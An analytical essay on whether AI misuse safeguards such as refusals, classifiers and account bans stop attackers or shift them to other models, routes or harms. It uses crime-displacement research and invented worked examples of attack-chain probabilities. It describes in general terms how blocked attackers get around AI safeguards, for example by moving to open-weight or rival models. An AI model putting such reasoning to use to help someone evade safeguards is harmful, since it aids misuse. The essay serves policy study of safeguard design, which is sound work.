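# Do AI Misuse Safeguards Stop Attackers or Shift Them to Less Guarded Steps?

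## What does it mean for a safeguard to shift misuse instead of stopping it?

A safeguard is any measure that makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system harder to misuse. For example, AI companies train models to refuse certain requests, run automated filters over what users ask and what the models answer, close the accounts of people who break the rules, and ask some customers to prove who they are. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence.

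Companies guard some subjects far more heavily than others, and biology is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched that year with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. People disagree about what happens to the few users with bad intentions whom such a filter turns away.

On one view, most determined attackers go elsewhere when a safeguard blocks them. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), which argues that refusals also slow down defenders, says that after AI companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". The policy researcher Helen Toner gives a reason to expect this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability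 falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that one company holds today will be cheap and widespread within a few years. In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a model can recognise most misuse. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

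On the other view, every obstacle helps, even if some people get past it. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers layer safeguards in training, in deployment and afterwards, so that one layer's failure does less damage. Anderljung and Hazell concede that some people could escape restrictions by training their own models, but still think it worthwhile to reduce the number who are able to do harm. In September 2026, David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was encouraged by a set of cases in which Anthropic had caught and disrupted attempted misuse. His essay for the organization, *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, argues that such attempts show why safeguards are important. The cases are good evidence that people attempt misuse and that a company catches some of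 them, but much weaker evidence about where those people went next.

People who disagree about whether safeguards shift misuse sometimes have different kinds of shift in mind. An attacker can move to another chatbot, technique, weapon or victim, and a safeguard may prevent some of these moves much better than others.

### Attack chains, uplift and dual-use knowledge

Serious harm usually takes several steps, and an attack chain is the sequence an actor must complete to cause a given harm. In Narayanan and Kapoor's outline of a cyberattack, the attacker gathers information about the target, writes a deceptive message, takes over an account, extracts data and hides the traces. Their outline of a biological attack consists of obtaining materials, laboratory work and dissemination. An AI system may help a great deal with one step and hardly at all with the next.

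Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, speed or scale that comes from using an AI system, compared with the best alternative. If an equally good alternative is easily available, the AI system gives almost no uplift, and a safeguard on it barely hinders the attacker. Anthropic uses the word in a similar sense when it warns that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Any claim about uplift is therefore also a claim about the alternatives, whether or not anyone has checked it.

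*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote with several partners, turns the idea into a calculation. A developer first estimates the risk without its assistant, based on how long it would take a novice to do the harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk with the assistant available and the safeguards on. The difference is the uplift that remains. The baseline therefore includes the risk that exists without the assistant. As other sources of help improve, that risk rises, and less of the total is due to the guarded model.

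*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also distinguishes between forms of uplift, including a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger, better defended victims. A criminal whose success rate stays the same can still do twice the damage by attacking twice as often.

Misuse is hard for companies to block because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A question about either could come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner. Wherever a company draws its line, it will turn away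 some legitimate users and let through some malicious ones.

### The Misuse Chain

Safeguards on AI models are one of many kinds of defence, which can be placed along the three stages of Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain. Someone who intends harm first needs capabilities, the misuse then causes harm, and society can respond afterwards.

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter summary, uses the example of pornographic fakes of real people. At the capabilities stage, a company can block its image generator from producing sexual pictures. At the harm stage, social media platforms can identify the fakes and stop them from spreading. At the response stage, the company can revoke the culprit's access and courts can punish the culprit, which may also deter others.

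The capabilities in question need not involve AI. Someone who designs a toxin on a computer still needs the ingredients to make it, so Anderljung and Hazell also count checks on orders at chemical synthesis companies as a capabilities measure. They suspect that these checks matter more than restrictions on the model. They also point out that an early measure can help at a later stage. A log of a model's outputs may prevent nothing by itself, but the police can use it to trace an attacker afterwards.

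They generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, when more is known about what a person is doing and safeguards interfere less with legitimate use. Restrictions on capabilities are justified when the possible harm is very large, when later defences are weak, or when the restriction can be narrow.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) extend the same idea to five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. They apply it to spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one recipient. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (which they call avoidance), train staff to spot such messages and let very few people open the most sensitive files (defence), and keep misleading documents on its servers so that a thief steals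 useless information (remedy). None of these measures depends on which AI model wrote the message, so a fraudster who switches chatbots still faces them. Late defences therefore appeal to anyone who worries about displacement, the movement of harmful activity elsewhere because of a preventive measure.

The Misuse Chain sorts what everyone other than the attacker can do about an attack. It is easy to confuse with an attack chain, which lists what the attacker has to do. A whole attack chain, from first question to finished weapon, may fit inside the Misuse Chain's capabilities stage.

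### Four ways of going elsewhere

Criminologists have argued about displacement for decades, mostly over burglary. According to the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022), people assumed for a long time that locks and alarms merely moved burglars along, because they don't remove the motive, such as needing money for drugs. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five things an offender can change: the time, the place, the target, the tactic or the type of offence. The useful categories are slightly different for AI, because a refusal usually deprives the attacker of a helper.

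Suppose a burglar wants the jewellery in a particular house. He asks a locksmith to open the front door, and the locksmith refuses.

A safeguard shifts misuse when someone whom an AI model has refused keeps the same plan and gets help elsewhere. That help may come from a rival company's model, a textbook, a knowledgeable acquaintance, or an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so that its developer can no longer enforce safeguards. What the refusal achieves depends on how much worse the substitute is. Anthropic's Fable 5 has this kind of substitution built in. When its classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, detects a forbidden category, the system passes the question to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback. This protects people only to the extent that attackers can't easily find better help than the fallback gives, and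 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

The burglar can also get inside another way, by climbing through a window. In *Attack Trees*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (1999) works through a similar case with invented prices. The cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. When the owner raises that person's pay, the bribe rises to $80,000, so the thief hires thugs to make threats instead, for $60,000. The countermeasure has shifted the attack, but it has also tripled the price, and a thief with a budget of $30,000 can no longer afford it.

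A third possibility is that the burglar robs the owner in the street when she wears the jewellery. Her loss is the same, but the new route has its own steps and obstacles, and securing the door or windows doesn't affect it. A new route can also be worse than the old one, as in EUCPN's example of a burglar who turns to armed robbery.

Finally, the burglar can change his aim and break into the house next door, or take up shoplifting. The lock has then protected the first owner, but someone else is harmed. Whether society gains depends on how the new crimes compare with the ones prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement benign when the new crimes are fewer or less serious. In its example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area while 50 more occur in another, a net reduction of 50 crimes.

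These four switches call for different responses, and the claim that attackers will "just go somewhere else" could be true of any one of them and false of the other three. If attackers change helpers, it makes sense to check whether other developers guard the same step. If they change technique, a safeguard has to cover the purpose of the step and not just the best-known method. If they change route, it is better to place defences at a point that many routes share, or late in the Misuse Chain. If they change the harm itself, the only fair test is to compare the old harm with the new.

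All four describe one person who changes his plans. If the police arrest the burglar and a stranger starts burgling the same area, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls that replacement rather than displacement. When a company bans an account and similar requests arrive from a new one, that could be either, depending on whether the same person is behind both accounts.

### Giving up, delay and exposure

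Some people give up when a safeguard blocks them instead of switching to another route. How many give up depends on who they are, and the AI Security Institute's approach relies on this. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then estimating how far that effort dissuades people in the real world. Testers can measure the effort, but dissuasion is harder to estimate because it depends on how badly people they don't know want to do harm.

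*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight releases, shows that a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can remove it, because it may still deter opportunists. It is worth having only if the opportunistic misuse it deters, plus any advantage of avoiding an irreversible release, outweighs the friction for defenders and the benefits other users forgo, and that isn't guaranteed.

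Delaying misuse is different from stopping or shifting it. The burglar still finds his second locksmith, but it takes him a month. That month is worth little on its own, but a lot if the owner uses it to move the jewellery to a bank. Toner makes this kind of case for slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", time in which to patch systems, stockpile protective equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the interval as a race between defenders and adversaries. If defences take two years on average to put in place, and adversaries find a substitute in three months on average, the defenders have about an 11 percent chance of winning within a year. The rates are illustrative, but they show that the value of a head start depends on how fast each side moves.

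Moving from one helper to another can also expose an attacker. A burglar who asks several locksmiths for help risks one of them calling the police. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of refusals, but they see a similar advantage in models that a company runs on its own computers. An analyst can review hundreds of requests from an account together, which makes intent far easier to judge than it is for a model faced with a single question, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Defenders lose this advantage when an attacker switches to an open-weight model on his own machine, because they can no longer see his requests, even though the model may give him worse help.

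### What "moving to an unguarded step" could mean

When a safeguard blocks attackers at one step, turning to an unguarded step often does not help them, because the attack may require both. The common worry that blocked attackers will move to an unguarded step overlooks this. Schneier's attack trees show the distinction by drawing an attack as a goal with branches beneath it. Some branches are alternatives: a thief can pick the lock of a safe, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Others are joint requirements. To get the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud, and doing one well does not make up for failing at the other.

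An attacker can substitute one step for another only if the two are alternatives. If every step in a chain is necessary, help with a later step doesn't get the attacker past a blocked one, just as a getaway car doesn't help a burglar who can't get into the house. How much the blocked step lowers the odds of the whole attack can be calculated.

Saying that a safeguard shifts misuse could mean several things. The attacker may have completed the blocked step with another helper and now be using the AI for the rest, which it would have helped with anyway. He may have switched to a route that doesn't include the blocked step. Or the blocked step may never have been the difficult one. Narayanan and Kapoor make this last argument about biological weapons. They wrote that the information models refuse to give was already on the internet, and that the hard parts lie in the practical work, where most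 questions sound like ordinary biology. If they are right, the safeguard is in the wrong place. But that would be true even if no attacker ever changed his plans, so evidence of displacement would neither support nor refute their argument. Similarly, a record of a user who meets a refusal and then asks about a later stage does not show that he has found a way around the blocked step.

However, attackers have limited money and time, and help with an unguarded step can free some of both for the guarded one. The burglar with the free car can spend what he saved on a crooked locksmith. This helps him only if extra effort can get him past the blocked step, and with some steps it hardly can. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes what success nuclear controls have had to the weapons' dependence on enriched uranium, a physical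 bottleneck. Money saved on the rest of the project does not make the uranium easy to get. Information that an AI model withholds is a less secure bottleneck, because a single capable substitute, once public, can supply it to everyone.

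## When does blocking one step make the whole attack less likely?

If every step of an attack is necessary, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones are done. An attacker with a one in two chance at each of two steps has a one in four chance of completing both. Halving the chance at one step therefore halves the chance of the whole attack, however easy the other steps are.

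An attacker who can choose between several routes, and knows how good each one is, takes the best. Making any other route worse has no effect, and making the best one worse helps only until the next best becomes more attractive. People who say that every obstacle helps are relying on the product rule, which applies to steps that must all succeed, while people who say that attackers will just go elsewhere are relying on this best-route rule. Both rules are correct, and a real attack usually involves both required steps and alternative routes.

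### A worked example

Suppose an attack takes three steps, A, B and C, and an attacker without AI has chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 of completing them. These numbers are invented, as are those below. The chance of completing all three steps is the product, 0.04, so 4 attempts in 100 succeed. If an AI model raises the chance at step B from 0.2 to 0.5, 10 attempts in 100 succeed, an uplift of 6 percentage points.

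A safeguard that completely blocks the model's help with step B returns the attacker's overall chance of success to 0.04. It can't lower that chance further, because refusing to help him doesn't reduce what he could already do. If he finds a poorer substitute, such as a weaker model that gives him a 0.35 chance at step B, his overall chance is 0.07 and the block has removed half the uplift. The other half now comes from the substitute, so strengthening the original model's safeguard wouldn't reduce it.

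Now suppose the AI also raises the chance of success at step A from 0.5 to 0.8, and nobody guards that step. The attack succeeds 16 times in 100 without a block, and 6.4 times in 100 with a complete block on step B. Guarding only step B therefore still removes 80 percent of the uplift, reducing it from 12 percentage points to 2.4.

| Situation | Step A | Step B | Step C | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
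| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| AI helps with B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Complete block on B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Block on B, poorer substitute | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| AI helps with A and B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| AI helps with A, complete block on B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.064 |

In this case, the block prevents 9.6 attacks in every 100 attempts, up from 6 when the AI helped only with step B. More attackers now get through step A, so step B can stop more of them.

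However, 0.064 is still 60 percent higher than the risk without AI, and it would rise if AI gave more help with the other steps. If AI made steps A and C certain to succeed, the blocked attacker would have a 0.2 chance of success, five times his chance without AI. That is the maximum, because a chain of necessary steps can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. A good block on one step therefore limits how much help with the others can raise the risk, but that limit may be well above today's risk.

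The value of the block also depends on how much the AI helps at that step. If the model had raised the chance of success at step B only from 0.45 to 0.5, blocking it would have cut the chance of the whole attack by just a tenth. Even at a very difficult step, a refusal does little if the model's help makes little difference there.

### The risk chain model

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) apply the product rule to biological attacks to ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few organisations with a lot. In their risk chain model, an actor must complete several steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power among actors follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

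Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack did happen, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source when the attack takes fewer steps. In an invented example, 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of succeeding at every step, and one strong actor has a 0.9 chance. If the attack has five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for the weak actors combined and 0.59 for the strong actor. With only two steps, it is 10 for the weak actors and 0.81 for the strong actor.

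A technology that removes a step would therefore change who is dangerous, as well as how dangerous they are. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) assumed that AI tools could not yet reliably remove a step, so it modelled attackers with and without AI as following the same steps. That assumption was about the tools of mid-2024, and AI systems now carry out much longer tasks unaided.

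When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. They recommend making steps difficult enough and ensuring that attackers can't easily bypass them. Even a very hard step offers no protection if there is an easy way around it.

Walsh estimated the chance of completing a chain of this kind, with five steps from the first idea to the use of a weapon. The data came from an OpenAI experiment that gave 100 people five written planning tasks, roughly one for each step. Half had only the internet, and half also had a chatbot. Experts scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as stand-ins for the chance of success, drew one value for each step from the distribution of scores, multiplied the five values, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average overall chance was 0.005 without the chatbot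 and 0.017 with it.

That is more than a threefold increase, yet OpenAI had found no statistical difference between the two groups, and neither had a similar study by the research organisation RAND. The results differ because the threefold figure comes from multiplying the chances of success at five steps. If the gain were spread evenly, the chance at each step would have to rise only from about 0.35 to 0.44, which is less than one point on the experts' scale. A difference that small could easily be random variation, but multiplied over five steps it more than triples the overall chance. The result is better evidence of how strongly small gains compound than of what a chatbot adds. Small obstacles compound too, so lowering the chance of success at each of five steps by a fifth cuts the chance of the whole attack by two thirds.

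Walsh acknowledges that writing an accurate plan is different from carrying it out, that the chain may oversimplify, and that some attacks may not include every step. The number of steps is also a choice, and an earlier version of Walsh's paper had six. Splitting one step in two and giving each half the original step's probability makes the attack look much less likely without adding any information about it.

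### What if the steps are not independent?

The main weakness of both versions of the risk chain is that they treat the steps as independent. Walsh drew the value for each step separately, so a simulated attacker could be very good at one step and very bad at the next. Real people who are good at one technical task tend to be good at others. If half of all attackers have a 90 percent chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 10 percent chance, the average at every step is 50 percent. Treating the steps as independent then gives the whole attack about a 3 percent chance of success. But the skilled half would succeed 59 percent of the time and the others almost never, so the true average is about 30 percent, nearly ten times as high. Sandberg and Nelson's version avoids part of this problem because an actor's power affects the chance at every step.

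How many attacks a safeguard prevents also depends on how much skill carries over between steps. If most of the people who need help with one step would have failed at another anyway, blocking that help prevents few attacks.

Attackers can also move effort between steps. In the worked example, an attacker who saves months on step A might spend them on step B and raise his unaided chance of completing it from 0.2 to 0.3. His overall chance with the block in place would be 0.096 instead of 0.064, and the block would remove just over half of the uplift instead of 80 percent.

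He might also be able to try again. Three independent attempts at a step with a 0.2 chance of success give him a 0.49 chance of succeeding at least once, almost as high as with the AI's help. This applies only if a failed attempt sets him back little and the attempts are independent. Someone who fails because he doesn't understand the task will probably fail the same way next time, and a failed attempt may use up materials or attract the police.

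Finally, a decision at one step can change how much harm the attack does. Walsh points out that a more dangerous agent can be harder to obtain, and that more severe disease can prompt a stronger public health response, which reduces the damage. In that case, a single estimate of the harm from a successful attack is misleading.

The product rule still holds exactly if each step's probability is conditional on what came before. But multiplying separate estimates for each step can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten. The 80 percent in the worked example also depends on the attacker doing no better at step B after the block than he did before AI.

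### Adding a second route

In the earlier example, the attacker with AI help at steps A and B has a 0.16 chance of success without the block and 0.064 with it. Suppose another route to the same harm uses none of these steps and has a 0.03 chance of success without AI and 0.12 with it. The attacker ignores this route at first because the original one is better both with AI and without. Once the safeguard blocks step B, he switches to the other route because 0.12 is better than 0.064.

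The attacker's chance of success has fallen from 0.16 to 0.12, so the same block that removed 80 percent of the uplift now removes only a third of it. Once the chance at step B drops below 0.375, the original route is worse than the alternative and the attacker switches. A weaker block that got the chance below 0.375 would therefore have worked just as well, and a stronger one would achieve nothing more, even if it made step B impossible. It also no longer matters that a less capable model could get him to 0.35 at step B, because he isn't attempting that step.

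If AI had raised the second route only to 0.06, the block would have worked exactly as before. A critic of a safeguard therefore has to show that another route is better for the attacker than the blocked one is after the block, not just that it exists. The larger the difference, the more of the safeguard's benefit disappears.

A second safeguard that removed the AI's help with the alternative route would return that route's chance of success to 0.03. The attacker would go back to the original route, with its 0.064 chance, and the reduction in uplift would again be 80 percent. A single measure could also work on both routes if they shared a step. A step that most routes to a harm must pass through, and that has few substitutes, is called a chokepoint. If both routes end with the same step and a measure halves the chance of completing it, the original route falls from 0.16 to 0.08 and the alternative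 from 0.12 to 0.06. The original route is still more likely to succeed, so the attacker has no reason to switch.

The best-route rule is a worst case because it assumes that the attacker knows all his options and compares them correctly. Many people stick with a familiar plan or misjudge the alternatives. If half of the blocked attackers switched and half carried on without the AI's help, their average chance of success would be 0.092, and the block would remove a little over half of the uplift. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, make the related criticism that most security models assume terrorists are rational or strategic. Their own model also allows for attackers who are not.

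### The net effect of a block

The examples so far treat all successful attacks as equally harmful. If the substitute might do more or less damage than the original plan, it is easier to work with expected harm, which is the chance of success multiplied by the damage a successful attack would do.

Suppose that attackers plan N attempts, each with an expected harm of H, and a safeguard blocks them all. A share d of the attackers switch to something else, and the rest give up. Let h be the expected harm of a substitute attempt relative to a blocked one, so that each substitute has an expected harm of h × H. The total was N × H before the block and is d × N × h × H afterwards. The reduction, as a fraction of the original harm, is

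1 − d × h.

Carrying on without AI counts as a substitute here. Even if every attacker switches to a substitute, which makes d equal to 1, the block reduces expected harm in all three versions of the worked example. In the simplest version, the attacker's chance of success falls from 0.10 to 0.04, so h is 0.4 and the reduction is 60 percent. With the poorer model, h is 0.7 and the reduction is 30 percent. With the second route, h is 0.12 divided by 0.16, or 0.75, and the reduction is 25 percent. These percentages are lower than the earlier ones because they are shares of the total risk, including the risk that exists without AI.

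The net effect is zero when d × h equals 1 and negative when d × h is greater than 1, so a block increases expected harm only if h is greater than 1/d. If everyone switches, the substitutes only have to be more harmful than the blocked attempts. If half of the attackers switch, the substitutes have to be more than twice as harmful, and if a quarter switch, more than four times. With d at 0.5 and h at 3, for example, the net effect is −0.5, which means the block increases expected harm by half.

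An attacker who wanted to do as much harm as possible, and who knew his options, would already have chosen the most harmful one, so blocking it could only push him to something less harmful. For h to be greater than 1, he must have preferred the original plan for another reason, such as cost, convenience or publicity, or not have known about the alternative until he was refused and looked for one. This is more plausible for a fraudster, who wants money and doesn't care how much damage he does, than for someone planning mass murder. It is also less likely when the blocked plan was among the most harmful possible, as with the biological weapons that AI companies guard against most heavily.

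A low value of d can still be misleading, because the people who switch may be the most dangerous ones. Suppose that ten capable attackers out of 100 account for 80 percent of the expected harm. A block makes the other ninety give up, but the ten find an equally good substitute. Only a tenth of the attackers have switched, so d is 0.1. But each switcher is eight times as dangerous as the average blocked attacker, so h is 8, and the block has reduced expected harm by only 20 percent. Sandberg and Nelson's finding about powerful actors suggests that something like this is likely for attacks with many steps. The number of users who give up after a refusal is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the block prevents, unless capable users are counted separately from incapable ones.

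The formula leaves out the burden on legitimate users and the value of delay. It also leaves out diffusion of benefits, which is a fall in harmful activity beyond the places or methods that a measure targeted. Crime researchers have measured both displacement and diffusion for many ordinary offences.

### Attackers who watch the defences

The discussion so far has covered how attackers react after a defender blocks a step. A sensible defender would anticipate that reaction, and many counterterrorism researchers since 2001 have tried to calculate how to do so.

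The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of biological threats did not account for how terrorists respond to defences, according to the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The department used an event tree, a method that engineers developed for accidents and storms, in which each branch has a fixed probability. It treated terrorists' decisions as random events and estimated their probabilities without considering how much damage each choice would do. The National Academies committee recommended models in which terrorists observe the defences and choose accordingly. In one proposed model, the government makes investments too large to hide, the attacker picks whatever will do the most damage, and the government then uses what it has bought to limit that damage. The committee calls this approach very conservative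 because it prepares for the worst the attacker could do.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to spend a limited budget against chance and against an opponent. A defender facing chance should concentrate spending on the sites where it has the greatest impact, while a defender facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither approach matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion.

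Suppose an attack would do 10 units of damage at one site and 8 at another, and each million dollars spent on a site reduces the damage there by one unit. The defender has four million dollars. If the defender spends it all on the first site, the damage there falls to 6, but the attacker chooses the second site and does 8. The first two million reduced the worst case from 10 to 8, and the next two million didn't reduce it any further. The defender would have done better to spend three million on the first site and one million on the second, which leaves 7 at each.

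Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, found that this logic holds even if the two sides care about different things. The defender's best strategy is to make the attacker's best option worth as little as possible to the attacker.

These results apply to alternative routes, not to the steps of a single route. An attacker who must complete both step A and step B can't choose the weaker one, so halving the chance of success at the better guarded step reduces the chance of the whole attack as much as halving it at the other. Spreading defences is a good idea across routes that don't share a step, but may not be within a single route.

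Bier (2005) argues in *Choosing What to Protect* that a defence can be so good that it makes things worse. The report is a plain account of a model that Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) published under the same title. In the model, an attacker sees how well the defender has protected each target and attacks the one with the highest chance of success multiplied by its value to him. The defender does not know how much the attacker values each target. Protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely, so Bier concludes that a target can be "too secure". The defender may prefer to leave it more vulnerable, even if better protection is free.

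This can happen in a simplified case, again with invented numbers. An attacker values two targets equally, but the defender would lose 10 if an attack on the first succeeded and 100 if an attack on the second did. An attack on the second has a 0.2 chance of success, which the defender can't change. If an attack on the first has a 0.25 chance, the attacker chooses the first, and the expected loss is 2.5. If the defender improves security until that chance is 0.1, the attacker chooses the second instead, and the expected loss rises to 20. In the terms used above, d is 1 and h is 8.

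This attacker always attacks something. Bier also considers one with an opportunity cost, who attacks only if it is worth more to him than the alternatives, such as using his time and money elsewhere or avoiding retaliation. Suppose he attacks only if his chance of success is above 0.22. He would still attack the first target at 0.25. Once the defender improves its security, his chances at the two targets are 0.1 and 0.2, so he gives up. The same investment that increased the loss eightfold against the determined attacker prevents this one from attacking at all. Bier found that as the opportunity cost increases, the best level of protection first rises and then falls. It falls because defenders don't need to spend much on stopping people who were already unlikely to attack.

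Blocking one step also helps less when attackers have more acceptable substitutes. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those of more than 100 storeys get it. Society gains almost nothing if terrorists are happy to attack buildings of 99 storeys, but protecting a few famous buildings may be well worth the money if those are the only ones terrorists care about. Similarly, screening containers at the ports that ship 80 percent of them may be useless if smugglers can move to the ports that ship the other 20 percent. How much an AI safeguard helps depends on whether attackers regard other models, methods and weapons as good enough.

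Bier's analysis also gives a reason to be cautious about letting each company choose its own safeguards. When every owner protects only his own building, part of his benefit comes from diverting the attacker to someone else's, so owners as a group can spend too much. Bier suggests that more secure post offices may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. AI companies face a similar incentive. If a refusal sends a malicious user to an equally good rival, the company benefits from not being the one that helped, but the victim is no safer.

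In Bier's model, defenders should advertise their defenses, because an attacker who knows that the most valuable targets are well protected may choose a less damaging one or give up. The advice changes if attackers are unsure which targets are valuable, since they can learn this from what the defender protects, or if they enjoy the challenge, as some hackers do. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a related dilemma for defenders who know more than the attacker about where they are weak. AI companies can't hide what their models refuse, because anyone can find out by asking, but they can keep secret how they monitor accounts.

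When there are too many targets to protect, Bier recommends making all attacks harder, for example through intelligence work that catches plotters early. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also distinguishes guarding a single site from measures such as border defence and intelligence, which protect every site if they succeed. An AI model's refusal to help with one subject is closer to guarding a single site. An investigation of a suspicious account that ends in an arrest protects every target, including those the attacker would have turned to next.

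## What has crime research found about displacement?

Since at least the 1970s, crime researchers have studied how often burglars, robbers, street drug dealers and other ordinary offenders switch to something else when they are blocked, and how much harm they then do.

*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, traces the old assumption that locks merely move burglars elsewhere to theories that social forces give some people a lasting drive to offend, or a need for a certain income from crime. Critics call this view hydraulic because it treats crime like water that rises in one place when pushed down in another.

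Rational choice theorists reply that offenders decide whether to commit a crime by weighing the reward against the effort and risk, usually in a hurry and with incomplete information. If something blocks the crime an offender planned, he switches to another only if it also seems worth it, and often it doesn't. In the Center's example, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has tightened its security. The criminologist Nick Tilley argues similarly that if people removed every lock and alarm, crime would surely rise, so locks and alarms must prevent some crimes altogether. That is a good argument against complete displacement everywhere, but it doesn't show how much crime any particular lock prevents.

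In a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright, 43 percent of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The Center expects career criminals, people with a drug habit and people who offend for money to switch most readily, and opportunists to stop. Even motivated offenders tend to stay close to the places and techniques they know. A burglar who changes neighbourhood has to arrange transport and learn the area, as EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) points out, and not all burglars are determined enough to do that.

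Rational choice theory can also explain diffusion of benefits. Offenders rarely know exactly where a measure stops applying. Some overestimate the risk in nearby areas, and others decide that crime there is no longer worth the effort.

### Six types of displacement

Crime can be displaced to a different place, time, target, method or offence, and criminologists often count a change of offender as a sixth type. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by the British security research centre CREST, includes a case of each. Some offenders moved a short distance from the streets that police were patrolling, while others thought the patrols were temporary and changed their hours. After a scheme to mark household property, burglars took less from homes and more from businesses. Pirates changed their tactics when maritime security improved. In one area where residents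 installed anti-burglary devices, burglary fell while robbery and thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, for example by passing on access cards.

In these terms, a person who takes a refused request to another AI model is changing method. Research on changes of method is therefore the most relevant to AI safeguards, but it is much scarcer than research on changes of place.

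### How researchers measure displacement

The usual design compares three areas before and after a measure: the target area, a buffer zone around it where displaced crime is most likely to appear, and a control area that the measure shouldn't affect. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a way to combine the three into one number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). If A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target area, the buffer zone and the control area, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after, then

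WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

In an invented example, burglaries fall from 100 to 40 in the target area, from 200 to 170 in the buffer zone and from 1,000 to 800 in the control area, where no measure was introduced. The control area's burglaries fell by a fifth, and the same fall elsewhere would have left 80 burglaries in the target area and 160 in the buffer zone. The target area therefore had 40 fewer than expected, while the buffer zone had 10 more, even though its count fell. The quotient is 0.0125 divided by −0.05, or −0.25, which means that displacement cancelled a quarter of the benefit.

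If burglaries in the buffer zone had fallen to 150 instead, the quotient would have been +0.25, a sign of diffusion. A quotient of −1 means that displacement cancelled the whole benefit, and anything below −1 means that the measure made things worse. These interpretations apply only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area, since otherwise there is no benefit to displace. In the formula for net effect, a quotient of −0.25 corresponds to a d × h of 0.25, if no crime moved beyond the buffer zone and the crimes are equally serious.

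The result depends on how large researchers make the buffer zone. A small zone misses offenders who travel further, but in a large one a few displaced crimes are hard to notice among all the others. Even in the small example, the 10 extra burglaries could easily be chance, because an area where 160 are expected will often have 150 or 170. A study that finds no displacement may have been unable to detect a modest amount.

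### What 102 evaluations found

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime instead of the offender. Examples include locks, street lighting, cameras and identity checks. Most AI safeguards similarly remove an opportunity without changing the motive.

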